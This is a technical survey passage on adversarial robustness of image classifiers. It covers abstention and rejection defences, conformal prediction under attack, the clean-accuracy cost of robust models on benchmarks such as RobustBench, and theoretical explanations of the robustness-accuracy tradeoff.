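In the original tests on SVHN, one attack on CCAT reached an error rate of 4.0% with 40 steps, 5.0% with 200 and 22.8% with 1,000. Against adversarial training, the same attack reached 38.4% with 40 steps and 49.9% with 1,000. Combining all the attacks and restarts raised CCAT's error rate to 39.1%. Stutz's group concluded that their model was harder to attack, but the measured error rate kept rising as the attacks got stronger, so it may still be well below the true rate.

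Chen and colleagues later tested CCAT with a larger collection of adaptive attacks. On SVHN, they measured error rates of 54.7% at 8/255 and 94.5% at 16/255, while Stutz and colleagues had reported 39.1% at 0.03 and 53.1% at 0.06. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT had an error rate of 72.3%, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained model with a simple confidence threshold. The two studies defined errors slightly differently, and Chen and colleagues allowed the models to decline 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results mainly to their stronger attacks.

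Forced abstention was an even bigger problem. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4, CCAT declined only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy under the lenient definition. Yet attacks that changed the image by at most 0.02 made the model abstain on 99.30% of the test images. This follows from the training target, because with a training budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the target confidence to about 55%. The 99.30% figure is a worst case, and random changes of that size may not have the same effect.

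### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Chen's group reject an image if it lies close to the decision boundary of an adversarially trained classifier, rather than if the model's confidence is low. Tramèr used the same rule to turn a classifier into a detector. Suppose the boundary is at least 6/255 from every clean image, the attacker can change an image by up to 8/255, and the model rejects anything within 2/255 of the boundary. If the attacker changes an image by less than 4/255, it stays more than 2/255 from the boundary and the model still answers correctly. A change of up to 8/255 can move the image at most 2/255 past the boundary, where the model rejects it. The attacker therefore can't make the model give a wrong answer, and needs at least half of the allowed change to make it abstain.

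Measuring the exact distance to the boundary is too slow, so the method, called CPR, classifies the image, runs a short PGD attack against its own answer, and rejects the image if the answer changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4/255. Chen's group chose this radius so that the model rejects about 5% of correctly classified clean images. With the check, each prediction takes the equivalent of about 22 forward passes instead of one.

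To test CPR, they attacked each image in both ways. One set of attacks searched for small changes that would make the check fail, and another searched for larger changes that gave the same wrong class a high probability both at the attacked image and at the point where the check ended. Since the check has no simple derivative, some of these attacks approximated it, as Athalye and colleagues had done against earlier defences. The table gives the resulting losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as percentages. The last column counts rejecting any change of up to a tenth of the budget as a full loss.

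| Method | Small rejections free | Small rejections charged |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% |

At 16/255, twice the training budget, TRADES had a loss of 84.9% with the confidence threshold and 78.1% with CPR, so CPR did better but still left most images vulnerable. CPR also tends to reject images with larger changes that another model could classify. On handwritten digits, where large changes are often easy to handle, CPR had a loss of 13.0% under a slowly falling ramp cost, against 7.5% for TRADES with a confidence threshold.

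### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

A model that resists attacks better is not necessarily better at detecting the attacks that succeed. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven adversarial training methods, including their own, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained two network designs with four augmentation schemes and repeated each run with three random seeds.

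The table shows results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better confidence score than a randomly chosen error. The last column gives the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, averaged over the levels of coverage reached as the threshold is lowered until the model answers everything, so lower is better.

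| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ranking quality | Average accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 97.49% | 12.32% |
| With weight perturbation | 85.28% | 53.57% | 96.56% | 11.64% |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 93.01% | 12.82% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.89% | 55.85% | 93.88% | 11.26% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 93.21% | 11.27% |
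| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97% | 50.35% | 93.19% | 14.03% |
| EV-AT (their method) | 88.16% | 55.38% | 96.98% | 10.70% |

IKL-AT, a relative of TRADES that uses a modified divergence, has the highest robust accuracy but ranks its errors worse than standard adversarial training. With a perfect ranking, its average accepted errors would be 9.6% instead of 11.27%. All four methods in the TRADES family have a ranking quality of 93% to 94%, while the two methods that train directly on attacked images exceed 96%.

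Even 93% is too low for a strict error target. About half the answers are wrong under attack, so the model needs to be confident in only a small proportion of its errors for the selective risk to exceed 5%. To meet that target, TRADES with weight perturbation and AugMix augmentation could answer only 26% of the attacked images, IKL-AT 23%, and TRADES-EMFF, which combines several estimates of uncertainty, 18%. These models had robust accuracies of 50% to 55%, so they had to withhold between about half and two thirds of the answers they would have got right.

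### Evidence instead of probabilities

Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training or EV-AT, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class, which can't be negative. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. The predicted probability of class c is

p_c = α_c / S, with α_c = evidence for c + 1 and S the sum of all the α

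With ten classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 10%. If the only evidence is 9 for "cat", the probability of "cat" is 10/19, or 53%, and if that evidence is 90, the probability is 91%. When the model is uncertain, it can therefore output little evidence, which keeps the probabilities spread out. It abstains when their entropy, a measure of this spread, is too high.

Training combines two losses. The first, computed on clean images, rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. The second compares the logarithms of the α values on the clean and attacked images, and PGD searches for the change to the image that makes them differ most. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no predicted probability can change by a factor of more than e^0.2, or about 1.22, so an attack can't greatly change the model's confidence. Adversarial training doesn't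 guarantee that such a limit holds for new images.

Averaged over the four augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10, EV-AT raised the mean of clean and robust accuracy to 71.84%, from 70.29% for TRADES with weight perturbation, and lowered average accepted errors from 7.68% to 6.52%. An epoch took about a third less time, and prediction still needs only one pass through the network. Part of the improvement comes from adversarial weight perturbation, which EV-AT also uses. With AugMix, removing weight perturbation raised EV-AT's average accepted errors from 6.67% to 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% for standard adversarial training.

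On CIFAR-100 with Cutout, EV-AT had better averages than IKL-AT. With basic augmentation, EV-AT's clean accuracy was about one point higher, but its robust accuracy was lower (27.83% against 30.77%), and its average accepted errors under attack were also worse.

The tests used AutoAttack and PGD with 20 and 100 steps. None of the listed attacks maximised confidence in a wrong class, although the training attack was designed to distort the evidence. AutoAttack is a weak test of confidence because its attacks only need to change the label. With standard adversarial training, ranking quality was higher under AutoAttack (97%) than on clean images (87%).

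Sournac's figures suggest that other attacks disrupt the ranking more. Across the augmentation schemes, 100-step PGD fooled IKL-AT on about four points fewer images than AutoAttack did. Yet with Cutout, PGD raised IKL-AT's average accepted errors from 12.14% to 14.06%. When Sournac's group used PGD and gave every method the same entropy score, EV-AT only narrowly beat TRADES with weight perturbation with Cutout, at 13.14% against 13.41%. An attack aimed directly at confidence, like the one Stutz's group used, could reduce that lead further or reverse it.

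### Sets of labels instead of abstention

Instead of abstaining, a model can use conformal prediction to return a set of labels, which is larger when its prediction is less certain. To make the set include the correct label 90% of the time, the operator runs the model on held-out images and finds a probability threshold that the correct label meets on about 90% of them. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability meets that threshold. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the correct label, not the share of inputs answered, as it does for a selective classifier.

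The guarantee requires new images to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, and an attack breaks this condition. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) approximately restores it by attacking the held-out images too. If the real attacker used the same procedure and budget, the two groups would be exchangeable and the guarantee would hold. The model gives the correct label a lower probability on attacked images, so the cutoff falls and the prediction sets get larger.

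The operator doesn't know the attacker's budget, so Qian and Xing aim for a range around the target, such as 88% to 92%. In their theory, for small perturbations, a stronger attack on the held-out images shifts the range of budgets the method can handle upwards without changing its width. The drawback is that the sets are larger than necessary for images that nobody has attacked. Adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller on four image datasets.

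The experiments are a weak test of security because they used only the single-step FGSM attack for training, calibration and testing. Even with the same budget, an attacker who used many PGD steps would produce images that no longer match the held-out ones. Other researchers have combined conformal prediction with randomized smoothing to get guarantees against every l2 change within a radius. One such method missed its target when Qian and Xing tried it on CIFAR-100 under an l-infinity attack of 8/255, which is consistent with the difficulty smoothing has with that norm.

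### Learning when to abstain

Attackers can also insert inputs into the stream of examples that a model learns from. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed a mathematical model in which a learner receives T inputs one at a time, and either answers or abstains on each before seeing its true label. Most of the inputs may come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can insert any number of others, correctly labelled, and the learner never finds out which ones the attacker inserted.

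Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, explains that every wrong answer and every abstention on an ordinary input counts as an error, but abstaining on an inserted input does not. Heinzler also corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs.

Abstention can work against an attacker in a simple case where the true rule is a threshold on a number line, with negative labels below it and positive labels above. The learner answers only when every threshold that fits the examples so far would give the same label, so it never makes a mistake. It abstains in the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. Among the first n ordinary inputs, at most two border the true threshold, so the nth falls in the gap with a probability of at most 2/n. Over 1,000 ordinary inputs, this adds up to at most about 14 abstentions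 on average. An attacker who adds examples can't raise that number, because the added examples are correctly labelled and can only narrow the gap.

This learner relies on every label being right. If labels are randomly corrupted, a single mislabeled example can make it rule out the true threshold. Heinzler designed a version for thresholds that tolerates this noise and has proven limits on both kinds of error.

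Other rules are harder to learn. Earlier work showed that, for any class of rules with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity), a learner can keep its total error over T inputs to roughly the logarithm of T if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that without this knowledge the error can grow as the square root of T, even when the VC dimension is 1. For a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, that means about 1,000 errors without this knowledge and 14 with it.

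In their proof, the attacker divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws on its own set of about 1,000 possible inputs, only one of which is positive. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are ordinary and all the others are inserted, but the learner cannot tell which block is the ordinary one. Abstaining on any input therefore carries an average penalty of 1/1,000. Answering "negative" is wrong about once in 1,000 times until the positive input appears, and in more than a third of the blocks it never does. Whatever the learner does, each input adds some fixed fraction of 1/1,000 to its penalty on average, so the total over a million inputs is on the order of 1,000.

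Edelman and Goel also designed a learner that answers only when a mistake would reduce its remaining uncertainty by a guaranteed amount, which limits how many mistakes it can make. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, its error grows roughly as the number of inputs to the power of 2/3, or about 10,000 for a million inputs. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can prevent a learner that cannot abstain from learning such rules robustly.

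These results concern simple rules and a learner that sees the true label after every input, so they don't give a guarantee for an image classifier in use. The attacker also has to decide whether to insert an input before seeing the ordinary input it would replace, so it can't make a small change to a particular user's image. A slightly altered copy of an earlier image would count as inserted, and the learner could decline to classify it without penalty. Chen and colleagues object to this leniency.

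## How much clean accuracy robust models give up

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly. That is 5.8 points below the best standard model, which scores 99.50%, but only 1.1 points below the leaderboard's own standard model, an ordinary convolutional network that scores 94.78%. On ImageNet, the most robust model has higher clean accuracy than the standard model listed beside it (78.62% against 76.52%), because it uses a newer and much larger network.

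Papers on robust training compare a new model's clean and robust accuracy with those of earlier robust models, but seldom include a standard model. *VanillaBench*, by Bunzel, compares 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones.

### Three baselines

The best standard model on a dataset is the natural baseline for an operator who could deploy either a standard or a robust model. But it may have a better design or far more training data than the robust model, so the gap in clean accuracy may not be due only to adversarial training.

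Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of the same year excludes later progress in standard models from the gap. This matters for early models. In 2018, the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.57%, and that year's robust models averaged 87.14%, about 6 points lower. The same-year comparison hardly changes the overall averages, because standard models had reached their highest scores by 2020 on CIFAR and by 2022 on ImageNet.

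Comparing an adversarially trained model with a standard model of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy that Bunzel reports against each baseline, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against best | Against best of same year | Against same architecture |
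|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

These averages include old and failed models. The largest loss on CIFAR-10 is 54.8 points, from a five-layer network trained for certification that has 44.73% clean accuracy. Four of the 98 models in the first row lost clean accuracy but still have less than 2% robust accuracy.

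The ten most robust models in each group lose less clean accuracy. Compared with the best standard model, they lose 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity group and 5.7 in the l2 group, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models also rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

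### Problems with the baselines

Bunzel found a matching architecture for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those matches are approximate. For example, nobody had published a standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, so the study uses the smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in l-infinity, 4.0 in l2, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where every match was exact.

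The large change on CIFAR-100 probably reflects a mistake. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 6 points. The exact-match average of 14.0 is therefore safer than 17.5, although it covers only ten models.

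Pairing a robust model with a standard model that only approximately matches it can also hide a loss. One robust l2 model appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.40 points of clean accuracy, but among the exact matches for the same l2 budget, every robust model is at least 0.84 points worse. Bunzel's ImageNet comparison makes the loss look smaller because it uses standard accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one was available.

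Extra training data affects the comparison with the best standard model. Bunzel tried to exclude models that used it, but the top scores did not change. The top ImageNet score, 91.00%, belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a web-scale collection of images and captions, so the filter evidently failed to exclude it. Some robust models also used extra data, including about a quarter of the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10. An operator can still use the best-model baseline to see what accuracy is available elsewhere, but it overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself.

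### The current leaders

The most robust model in each of Bunzel's four groups uses MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 in l-infinity, this model has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The figure of about 75% for the best model on the leaderboard comes from this result. An attack that approximates the operator's gradient lowers the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench now ranks models by the lower figure, and MeanSparse has lost first place in every group.

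The table combines Bunzel's AutoAttack figures with the lowest known results from RobustBench, including its CIFAR-100 leaderboard and the model collection that Croce and colleagues maintain.

| Dataset and norm | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, lowest known | Current leader, clean | Current leader, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
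| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The large network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in l-infinity, but the newest models listed there date from 2024, and at least one later result is better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with TRADES and 50 million generated images. In l-infinity, it reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.7 points below that of the best standard model, compared with 5.8 points for the Bartoldson network.

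The robustness figures for this model come from AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack might lower them. The model is a plain transformer without an added operator like MeanSparse, so there is less reason to expect a large drop. Training took 10,000 epochs, or about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI processors at the speed Wu's group report and with 50,000 images per epoch.

### When the loss is worth accepting

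A robust model makes more errors on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so the better choice depends on how many inputs are attacked. If that share is p, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

Suppose the robust model has z points less clean accuracy than the standard model and r points more robust accuracy. The two models are equally accurate when (1 − p) × z = p × r, or

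p = z / (z + r)

A standard model with 99.50% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy has the same overall accuracy as the current leading robust model on CIFAR-10 when attackers alter 7.3% of inputs. If 73 of 1,000 inputs are attacked and 927 are not, each model classifies about 922 correctly. The standard model's correct answers are all on unmodified inputs, while the robust model correctly classifies 868 unmodified inputs and 54 attacked ones.

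Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) used the same formula in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* and put the threshold for Mądry's CIFAR-10 model at about 17%. Their baseline was a standard model of the same design, with 95.2% clean accuracy. Against it, the current leader would break even at about 2%.

The calculation treats an error on an attacked input as no worse than any other error. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, explain why this can be unrealistic. If a bank approves an ordinary loan by mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court may order repayment. An attacker may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If an attacked error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

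p = z / (z + k × r)

The table shows the thresholds when errors under attack count the same as clean errors and when they count ten times as much, assuming the standard model has 0% robust accuracy. The group averages use Bunzel's architecture matches, with exact matches only for CIFAR-100.

| Robust model and standard baseline | z | r | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
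| CIFAR-10 leader, best standard model | 5.8 | 73.7 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 leader, RobustBench's standard model | 1.1 | 73.7 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 average, l-infinity | 7.6 | 53.4 | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 average, l2 | 3.5 | 76.4 | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 average | 14.0 | 32.1 | 30.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet average | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15.4% | 1.8% |

If attackers alter 1% of inputs, an operator with access to the best standard CIFAR-10 model should keep it when all errors are equally harmful, but should switch to the leading robust model when errors on altered inputs are ten times as harmful as other errors.

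Errors caused by attacks also differ in how much harm they do. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that the harm usually depends on the original class and the class the attacker wants, and that training should concentrate on the most harmful changes. In a malware detector, for example, making a malicious file look harmless is usually worse than the reverse. When harms differ like this, an operator should calculate r from the attacks that matter instead of averaging over all attacks.

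### Attackers, training costs and the threshold

Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, because they consider attacks too rare and other safeguards often better. In their example, a standard model has 95% accuracy and attackers alter 1% of inputs. Even if no attack on the robust model succeeded, it would be worth using only with a clean accuracy of at least 94.05%. With the current leader's robust accuracy of 73.71%, the acceptable loss in clean accuracy falls from 0.95 points to about 0.75.

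Training costs make robust models even harder to justify. If attackers alter 10% of inputs, the CIFAR-10 leader makes about 2.1 fewer errors per 100 inputs than the best standard model. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the system handles ten million inputs, which adds 10 cents per input. Each avoided error must then be worth at least $4.70 to cover the expense.

The thresholds also assume a strong attacker with full knowledge of the model. Weaker attacks do less damage to a standard model, which reduces the advantage of using a robust one. If an attack left the best standard model with 50% accuracy and the leading robust model with 90%, the threshold would rise from 7.3% to 12.7%.

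Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, but an attacker who can choose which inputs to submit may try many images offline and use only those that fool the model. The robust model is no better than the standard one on those images. Its advantage is then that such images are harder to find, which the formula doesn't include.

The share of attacked inputs isn't fixed either. Samsinger and colleagues model the situation as a game in which the defender picks a model and the attacker decides whether attacking pays. If each attempt costs half as much as a success earns, attacking a standard model that always fails is profitable, but attacking a robust model that fails 26% of the time loses money. If the robust model deterred every attacker, leaving only ordinary inputs, the threshold for the CIFAR-10 leader would fall from 7.3% to 5.8%. Most of the threshold therefore comes from the accuracy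 lost on ordinary inputs. Samsinger's group conclude that the largest share of inputs an attacker can alter may be the most important factor in practice, and neither side usually knows it.

### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Benz and colleagues (2021), cited in *GF-Score* (2026), found that robust accuracy after adversarial training can vary by more than 30 points between classes. Another 2021 study found that the weak classes follow a systematic pattern. *FERD* (2025) also describes models that become highly robust on some classes but remain vulnerable on others.

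The break-even point can therefore differ greatly between classes. Suppose adversarial training lowers one class's clean accuracy by 3 points and gives it 80% robust accuracy, while a second class loses 12 points and gets 45%. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful and the standard model fails under every attack, the break-even points are about 4% and 21%. If the classes are equally common, the averages give a break-even point of 11%, which is wrong for both. An attacker who can choose the class will pick the second one, so an operator needs clean and robust accuracy for each class.

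Several training methods are designed to reduce the differences between classes without giving up much average robustness. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews methods that give difficult classes more weight, vary the strength of the training attack by class, or train for the worst class directly. One method shifts robustness between similar classes. Some researchers report a tradeoff between helping the weakest classes and maintaining average robustness.

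### The four methods compared

Data augmentation is the only one of the four methods that often improves clean accuracy. In the collection by Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has 77.34% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.72% for the standard version, and 49.33% on corrupted images, compared with 39.48%. Accuracy under adversarial attack does not show similar gains.

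The table compares the methods, each used alone. Its figures come from different models and datasets, so they show what each method gives up and roughly how much, but not how the methods rank.

| Method | Clean accuracy | False abstention | Computation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Average loss of 4 to 14 points against exact architecture matches | None, because the model always answers | With a ten-step attack, nearly eight times as much per training step, or nine times with TRADES; none extra per prediction | Measured robustness to known attacks within a budget, without proof |
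| Data augmentation | Often unchanged or slightly higher | None, because the model always answers | Almost none extra for Cutout; about three times as much training for AugMix | Measured accuracy on common corruptions; almost no protection against an attacker |
| Randomized smoothing | On CIFAR-10 with a denoiser, down from 97.9% to 88.1% with light noise and 49.5% with heavy noise | On ImageNet with light noise, 12% of all images declined with 100 runs and 1% with 10,000, including some the model would have got wrong | Often 100 runs per prediction and 10,000 to 100,000 per certificate | Proof that no change within an l2 radius alters the answer, usually with a 0.1% chance of error |
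| Calibrated abstention | Underlying answers unchanged; on CIFAR-10 with a 2% error target, correct answers fell from 93.5% to 83.4% of all images | About 11% of would-be correct answers in the same test | Almost none extra | Limit on the error rate for inputs like the held-out data; almost no protection against an attacker for a standard model |

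## Why robustness costs clean accuracy, and what reduces the cost

Waseda, Chang and Echizen found in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2025) that adversarial training lowered a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.17% to 82.45% and raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 50.04%. Researchers disagree about why the network lost those 12 points. No training method can recover them if the cause lies in the task itself, but better methods can if the cause is too little data, too small a network or a poorly designed training objective.

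### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that a standard model gets part of its accuracy from patterns that an attacker can easily reverse, so a robust model can't rely on them. They prove this for an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

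Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. The sign of a single feature matches the class about 51% of the time. But the average of all the features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their mean for class +1 then becomes −0.03, and the accuracy of classifying by their average falls to 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

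Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this tradeoff. If p is how often the strong feature is right, and the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

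The factor of 19 is the ratio of 950 to 50, the sizes of two groups of inputs that look alike. In 1,000 clean inputs, about 50 have a strong feature that points to the wrong class and weak features that point to the right one. In 1,000 attacked inputs, about 950 have a correct strong feature and weak features that the attacker has reversed. These attacked inputs look the same as the 50 clean inputs of the other class, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 10 errors in 1,000 clean inputs. Even if all 10 fall among the 50, it gets only 20% of that group wrong, and therefore at most 20% of the 950 attacked inputs right, or 190.

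This limit applies to classifiers of any size, even with unlimited training data, but it doesn't establish whether real images behave like this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether standard networks rely on fragile patterns that also help with ordinary images.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
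2. Change the image slightly, so that a standard network classifies it as a cat. To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Label the changed image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

In one version the target class was random. In another it depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was assigned the target class "cat". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, including those from a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

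| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network learned to recognise real cats from pictures that show no cat, so the attack must have added patterns that real cats also have. The last row is the strongest evidence because its visible content always points to a wrong class, so a network that relied on that content would do worse than chance.

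In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites more recent supporting work by Elimadi, who found that robust models represent fewer features and that most of the missing ones are fragile.

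Not every attack exploits such features. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. A bigger gap in the argument is that a network may use fragile features without needing them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task where standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

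### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of model. In their example, each class is a cloud of points with the same spread around its own centre. A single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of input values.

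This explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy drops. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan et al., 2019) explains the drop using a problem in which the correct function is a staircase. Most inputs lie on a straight line through the steps, so a standard method can fit them from a few examples. A robust method must also keep its output flat around each input, so it has to learn each step separately. With few examples, it makes errors on steps it hasn't seen, even when the inputs are clean. The gap in clean error between the two methods shrinks as the number of examples grows.

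The extra examples don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard model labels new inputs, and the robust model trains on these and the original data. This keeps the robust model close to the standard one over the whole range of inputs, not just at the original training points. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that this eliminates the tradeoff in linear regression. In their neural network experiments, it lowered both clean and robust error compared with ordinary robust training. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain why labels matter so little by splitting robust error into a part that depends on correct labels and a part that depends only on whether predictions stay the same under attack. Unlabelled data can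 reduce the second part.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from training on generated images. Adding half a million of them raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by eight percentage points and also made it more robust. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than one more point, so the network's clean accuracy was still lower than a standard model's.

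More data doesn't always help. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy because the attacked images worked like data augmentation. With larger subsets the advantage disappeared, and eventually the robust models did worse than the standard one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that additional data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. Scarce data therefore can't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, although generated images did recover eight points on CIFAR-10.

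### Too simple a model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggests that the tradeoff may come from the limits of current classifiers rather than from the task. In his first example, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 values, their sum averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign almost always gives the right label. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and flip its sign.

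As in the task by Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier combines thousands of weak signals. But here a slightly more complex classifier can round each value back to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding removes the attack completely, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Among linear classifiers, the tradeoff is unavoidable. A classifier that uses a single value has 51% accuracy, both on clean inputs and under attack. If it adds up three values, its clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but it withstands an attack only when all three values are right, which happens 13% of the time. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

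robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ that doesn't depend on the number of input values. As clean error approaches zero, robust error must approach 100%.

Rounding is an easy fix, so Nakkiran also gives an example with no easy fix. The label is the output of a function that takes exponential time to compute. The input contains everything needed to compute it, plus the answer itself, written as a very small number. A standard classifier reads the answer and is always right. An attacker can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran says such an extreme case is unlikely in nature, but the same problem can arise if the function is merely too hard for the networks in use.

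Real networks partly fit this account. Small networks can fail completely at adversarial training, and larger ones do better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that models that learned more complex functions were usually more robust to gradient-based attacks, although simpler functions sometimes helped against one black-box attack.

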